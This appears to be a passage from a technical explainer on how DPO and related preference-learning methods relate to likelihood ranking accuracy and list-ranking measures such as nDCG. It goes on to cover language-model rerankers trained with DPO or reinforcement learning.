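*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models give the chosen response at least as high a likelihood as the rejected one. Ten reference models did poorly on most preference datasets. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses hardly helped, which makes sense, since imitating them provides no information about the rejected ones. Models trained with DPO or RLHF mostly scored below 60% on common datasets.

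To find out how much better they could have done, the researchers calculated the ranking accuracy of a perfectly trained policy. If a fraction $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

and it ranks the pair correctly when this ratio exceeds one. The table compares actual accuracy with this ideal on AlpacaFarm, a dataset for which the raters' proportions are available. Because the ideal depends on beta, the figures are medians over a range of values. The last two columns divide each log-likelihood by the length of the response.

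| Model | Actual | Ideal | Actual, per token | Ideal, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Accuracy in the first column is probably below chance because raters tend to choose the longer response, and longer responses tend to have lower likelihoods. Dividing by length brings accuracy just above chance, but nobody knows how to sample from a length-adjusted likelihood, so the adjusted ranking is weak evidence of what the policy would write.

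The gap to the ideal is real but probably smaller than it looks. The ideal assumes training on these pairs, which may not have been in the models' training data. It also depends on good estimates of $\alpha$. When all the raters of a pair agreed, the researchers set $\alpha$ just below one, which makes the ideal policy almost certain to rank the pair correctly. But with only a few raters per pair, some of the unanimous agreement will be due to chance.

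### Why DPO seldom reverses a ranking

A theorem in the same paper explains much of the gap for DPO. Let $a$ be the logarithm of the factor by which the reference policy favours the rejected response. The DPO loss on the pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)} + \beta a\right)$$

The likelihoods are in the right order when the first logarithm is at least zero, which happens exactly when the loss is no higher than $-\log\sigma(\beta a)$. With beta at 0.1, the thresholds are:

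| $a$ | Reference policy's odds for the rejected response | Loss needed to reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.644 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.313 |
| 50 | $5\times10^{21}$ to 1 | 0.007 |

Every pair starts training with a loss of 0.693, and any decrease means that implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. When the gap $a$ is 50, almost all of the fall in the loss happens while implicit reward ranks the pair correctly but likelihood still ranks it wrongly. Gaps of this size are common. For example, the chosen response only needs to have 50 more tokens than the rejected one, with each extra token having a probability of about 37%.

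Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and tracked which of 1,000 sampled training pairs had their ranking change. For Pythia, when held-out loss was lowest, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Training mostly widened the reward margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Likelihood accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

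This result, which the paper treats as a flaw in the objective, is partly what the KL penalty is meant to produce. If 73% of raters prefer the chosen response, the optimal reward margin is 1. With beta at 0.1, even perfect training then leaves the rejected response more likely than the chosen one whenever $a$, the reference model's log-probability gap in favour of the rejected response, exceeds 10. Calling this an error assumes that a good policy should give every preferred text a higher probability than every rejected one, however long or unusual the preferred text is.

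Chen, Malladi and colleagues defend likelihood as the more practical measure because users receive samples from the policy, not from the implicit reward. This is a good reason to study the policy's behaviour but a weaker reason to rank two fixed texts by likelihood, since the policy will almost never produce either of them word for word.

### Ranking accuracy and the quality of responses

The same paper compared likelihood-based ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a baseline. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses to training prompts. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though test loss was still falling.

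They then varied the reference policy's influence on the loss by multiplying its log-ratio by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 2. At zero, the loss trains the likelihood ranking directly. The pattern was similar. Accuracy and win rate moved together when the reference policy had more influence, but stopped doing so when the model moved far from it. So developers can train a policy to rank responses by likelihood more as the raters do, but the text it writes may get worse. The researchers suspect that widening the margin too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. The evidence comes from one small model and one dataset.

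### Ratios, not probabilities

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, work out what DPO does optimise. They define contextual preference accuracy as the agreement between the labels and the ranking by implicit reward, with half credit for ties. DPO decides a pair in favour of the chosen response when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)} > \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

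Training must raise the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The chosen response can still be the less likely of the two, and both may become less likely than they were before training. The paper cites the findings of Chen, Malladi and colleagues on this point and does not offer its own measure as a test of response quality.

It does prove that a low loss guarantees a high score on this measure. If the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by $\varepsilon$, accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so an excess loss of 0.02 lowers accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. But accuracy here means agreement with the labels, whatever they reward. In the worked example, the best possible accuracy is 90%, and the fitted reward reaches it by always scoring the early response higher.

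Wills and colleagues also measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. For any three responses, they add the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A. This sum, which they call the curl, is zero for every triple if and only if some set of rewards reproduces the preferences. It can be nonzero even when the raters' order is consistent. In the first section's example, where the odds of A over C had to be six to one, odds of three to one would give a curl of $\ln 2$. A larger network cannot remove the resulting error under either method.

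The distinction between the scores affects how to read a results table. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for making video advertisements, reports that DPO raised average preference accuracy from 50.2% to 57.4%. The first figure is the accuracy of the model before DPO by likelihood, and the second is accuracy after DPO by implicit reward. The earlier model would have scored exactly 50% by implicit reward, because all its implicit rewards are zero and a tie counts as half correct. Mixing the two scores therefore made little difference here. If the earlier model had scored 42% by likelihood, as two of the models on AlpacaFarm did, the apparent gain would have more than doubled.

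### Scores that only compare

A pairwise loss such as DPO's depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, whereas a pointwise loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared four methods of each type after tuning all eight in the same way. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods won between 19.0% and 21.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests, and the pointwise methods won between 13.5% and 17.3%. The groups separated in the same way with Mistral 7B. On an easier summarisation task with a 3B model, the two groups overlapped, and nearly every method won more than 90% of comparisons.

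Their explanation is that every prompt has an average score over its possible responses, and pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to change this average. Pairwise training does not directly reward changing it, so more capacity can go to pairs that are still in the wrong order. They support this explanation with small controlled experiments and limit the conclusion to fixed datasets of pairs.

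Pairwise labels determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. This doesn't affect the ranking when all the candidates answer the same prompt. But if a recruiter puts each CV into a separate prompt and asks for an assessment, the constants differ from CV to CV, and the labels don't make the resulting scores comparable, whether the reward is explicit or implicit.

### From pairs to lists

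The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to a complete ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best candidate, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K\mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

In the worked example, $e^{r}$ is 36 for right-early, 9 for wrong-early, 4 for right-late and 1 for wrong-late. A rater who ranked all four would put right-early first with probability 36/50, then wrong-early with probability 9/14, then right-late with probability 4/5. That order has probability 37%. Swapping the middle two, which puts both right responses on top, gives an order with half that probability, 18.5%. Such rankings would also link right-early to right-late, which the original pairs did not.

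Rafailov and colleagues sketched a Plackett–Luce version of DPO in an appendix. The derivation carries over because the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels at every stage of the Plackett–Luce product, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) notes. With two candidates, the loss is ordinary DPO. An explicit reward model can be fitted to the same rankings with the loss that search researchers call ListMLE, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out. Moving from pairs to lists therefore does not by itself break the equivalence between the two methods.

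However, labels rarely come as complete rankings. A shopper who buys five of twenty items leaves no record of their preferences among the five or among the other fifteen. The exact likelihood is then a sum over about 157 trillion rankings, all those that place the five bought items first. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a version of DPO for recommender systems, avoids this sum by using a simpler loss that is never smaller than the exact one.

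### When mistakes at the top cost most

People who search usually look at the first few results. The standard measure of a ranked list, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), therefore gives less credit to relevant items further down:

$$\mathrm{DCG@}N = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathrm{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{nDCG@}N = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@}N}{\text{DCG@}N\text{ of the best possible order}}$$

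Here $\mathrm{rel}_i$ is the relevance of the item in position $i$. With one relevant item, nDCG is 1 if that item comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and 0.29 if it comes tenth. Swapping the first two items can thus cost 0.37, while swapping the ninth and tenth costs about 0.01. An unweighted pairwise accuracy counts each swap as one mistake. Consider two models that each rank two lists of ten items, with one relevant item per list:

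| | Position of the relevant item | Pairs in the wrong order | Mean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1st and 10th | 9 of 18 | 0.64 |
| Model B | 5th and 6th | 9 of 18 | 0.37 |

Pairwise accuracy cannot distinguish the two methods. The Plackett–Luce loss compares the top candidate with all the others at once, but minimising it is not the same as maximising nDCG. *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes how LiPO, a listwise method related to DPO, comes closer to optimising nDCG by weighting each pair according to its contribution to the chosen ranking measure.

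When picking the best of several responses, only the top place in the ranking counts. In *RMGAP*, the implicit reward of the DPO-trained Tülu 3 model picked the correct response 31.1% of the time, and Skywork's explicit reward model of the same size did so 46.6% of the time. The two models were trained on different data, which may explain this gap, as it may the gap in their pairwise scores.

### Rerankers trained with DPO

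Search and recommendation systems usually work in two steps. A fast method collects candidates, and a slower model, the reranker, puts them in order. When a language model does the reranking, the candidates are part of the prompt and the response is the ordered list. A preference pair then consists of two orderings of the same items.

Lin, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *GReF*, built such a reranker for Kuaishou, a video app with more than 300 million daily users. It isn't a chatbot, but it generates a list item by item in the same way as a language model generates tokens. They first trained it to reproduce the order in which the existing system had shown videos. For DPO, they gave the item in position $P_i$ a score of

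$$S_i = \frac{1}{P_i} + U_i$$

where $U_i$ is 1 if the user clicked on the item and 0 otherwise. Sorting by this score gives the chosen list, and the order originally shown is the rejected one. If a user clicks on the second and fifth videos, the chosen list runs 2, 5, 1, 3, 4.

Position is part of the label by design. Clicked videos move to the front, and the clicked and unclicked groups each keep their old order. The authors designed it this way so that DPO would not undo what the model had learned in its first stage. Clicks probably add a further position effect, because people click on what they notice first. The offline test on Kuaishou data would not reveal either effect, because its task was to predict which items the existing system had shown.

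The reference policy was also trained to produce the rejected list, which is the hard case in the theorem of Chen, Malladi and colleagues. DPO may raise the odds of the chosen order without making it the more likely one, and this matters here because the reranker builds its list from its own probabilities and not from an implicit reward. DPO added less than half a point of nDCG to the first stage, which fits this account but could have other causes. DPO without the first stage did much worse, with an nDCG of 0.710 compared with 0.750 for both stages. In a week-long test on live traffic, the full system increased views by 0.33% and shares by 2.98% over the previous reranker, but the test did not isolate the contribution of DPO.

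Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *LLM as Explainable Re-Ranker for Recommendation System*, trained Mistral-7B to rank 15 films and give reasons. They fine-tuned it on good rankings, then ran DPO with shuffled versions as the rejected lists. For randomly retrieved candidates, nDCG@3 rose from 0.37 with no reranking to 0.48 with the untrained model and 0.53 with the trained one. For candidates from a conventional recommender, it rose only from 0.208 to 0.211. Shuffled lists are easy to tell from good ones because they are usually wrong nearly everywhere, so the model gets little practice at close decisions near the top.

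### Rerankers trained on a list score

The alternative is to compute nDCG for each list the model writes and use it as the reward. Developers can't follow its gradient, because nDCG changes only when items change places, so they use reinforcement learning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REARANK*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, which reasons about 20 passages before it ranks them. Their main reward measures how much of the possible improvement a new list achieves:

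$$r_{\mathrm{rank}} = \frac{\mathrm{nDCG}_{\mathrm{new}} - \mathrm{nDCG}_{\mathrm{initial}}}{\mathrm{nDCG}_{\mathrm{best}} - \mathrm{nDCG}_{\mathrm{initial}}}$$

This makes up 80% of the total reward, and the rest is for correct formatting. The researchers turned 179 labelled queries into about 12,000 training examples by drawing many sets of passages for each query. The table shows nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, on web search (TREC-DL), a mixture of other subjects (BEIR) and queries that require reasoning (BRIGHT).

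| Model | TREC-DL | BEIR | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.5 | 50.1 | 15.0 |
| Imitation of the best orders | 66.7 | 50.7 | 14.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, plain nDCG | 70.9 | 53.2 | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, share of possible improvement | 72.0 | 54.6 | 17.7 |
| The same model, without reasoning when tested | 68.2 | 52.9 | 16.4 |

Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation of ideal lists built from the same data. The adjusted reward's advantage over plain nDCG is harder to explain. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of all responses to a prompt and divides by the standard deviation. The initial and best nDCG are constant for a given prompt, so they cancel once every response is correctly formatted. The adjustment can therefore matter only through its weight relative to the formatting rewards, and part of the advantage may be due to chance.

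*Rank-R1* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. The model reasons about 20 documents and names the most relevant, earning 1 if its answer is correct and properly formatted and 0 otherwise. A sorting procedure builds the full ranking from repeated choices. On web search, the 7B model was slightly behind supervised fine-tuning (0.727 against 0.738 on one year's test), though it used only 18% of the data. On BRIGHT, the 14B model scored 0.205, compared with 0.167 for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning accounts for only about a third of that lead, adding 0.012 to the 0.193 that the untrained model scored when instructed to reason. Without that instruction, the untrained model scored 0.180, which fine-tuning lowered to 0.167.

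*ConFit v3* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of matching CVs to jobs, compares the two rewards directly. With the same starting model and data, training with Rank-R1's reward gave an nDCG@10 of 52.4, and training with REARANK's gave 55.0. The lead was only 0.3 points in another table, which appears to use one ranking pass instead of two. Removing the examples on which the model did worst helped more, raising the score from 55.0 to 58.0, because many of them counted strong candidates as unsuitable when those candidates had probably just never applied.

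None of these results compares DPO with two-stage RLHF. A list score is a formula applied to relevance labels, so it involves no reward model or Bradley–Terry fit that could introduce errors. The rerankers also differ in their base models, data and tasks. List scores can also be used with DPO. *CoRanking* (2025) samples several orderings, uses nDCG@10 to find the best and trains with DPO on pairs of the best ordering and each of the others. DPO then receives the same information as a reinforcement learner would, except for the size of the difference in scores, since a win by 0.01 produces the same label as a win by 0.80. To compare the methods, researchers would have to fit an explicit reward model to those same pairs and train a policy against it.

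### Position and early commitment in a list

Rerankers are prone to relying on where a candidate appears in the prompt, a shortcut that resembles early prediction. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) finds that models' preferences change when the same candidates are presented in a different order. Rankings can remain inconsistent even when each input position reaches the top equally often, or when the reranker scores well on the usual measures.

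The effect of training on this shortcut depends on the source of the training signal. In GReF, the labels favour the old order, so a better fit strengthens the preference for it, and an explicit reward model trained on the same lists would learn that preference too. A policy trained on nDCG can also gain by relying on the order it is given, even though nDCG contains no term for input position, because the first-stage search usually puts relevant passages near the top. Here the shortcut accompanies quality, and shuffling the input can break the link. Wang and colleagues rank three shuffled copies of each list and add up the positions. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) instead reorders the training inputs and gives more weight to movements between positions that are rare in the data.

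Ranking also has a close parallel to early commitment, because a model that writes its list from the top must choose the most important item first. If it has not compared the candidates beforehand, it makes that choice with the least preparation. In DPO, the implicit reward of the first item depends only on the prompt and the item itself, while the label applies to the whole list. Ordinary GRPO has a similar weakness when it uses a list score, because it gives every token in a response the same credit. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rank-GRPO* that a poor item in tenth place then receives credit for a good one in first place. Their method rewards each position only for its own item and those after it. This corrects the credit for later items, but the model still has to write the first item before any of the others.

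Reasoning before the list gives the model a chance to compare passages, and REARANK's scores fell on all three benchmarks without it. However, the reward depends only on the final order and the format. A policy that picks a top passage in its first sentence and then only justifies that choice gets the same reward as one that compares all 20 passages, if both produce the same list.

In *IRanker*, Feng, Hua and colleagues (2025) used a model that repeatedly removes the worst remaining candidate, so it decides the top place last instead of first. Using a 3B model, they compared this method with writing the whole list at once. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by the correct item's position, multiplied here by 100.

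| | Films, 20 candidates | Passages, 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, before training | 16.9 | 38.1 |
| Whole list, after reinforcement learning | 18.7 | 43.9 |
| Removing the worst, before training | 22.0 | 57.7 |
| Removing the worst, after reinforcement learning | 34.7 | 61.0 |

Repeatedly removing the worst candidate worked better than producing a complete ordering at once, even before training, and on films it also gained far more from training. This may be partly because it postpones the top choice. But it also requires only one item per step, its prompt gets shorter as candidates are removed, and the two versions trained on different rewards. Comparing it with a version that repeatedly picks the best remaining candidate would separate these explanations, because that version would keep the small steps but make the top choice first.
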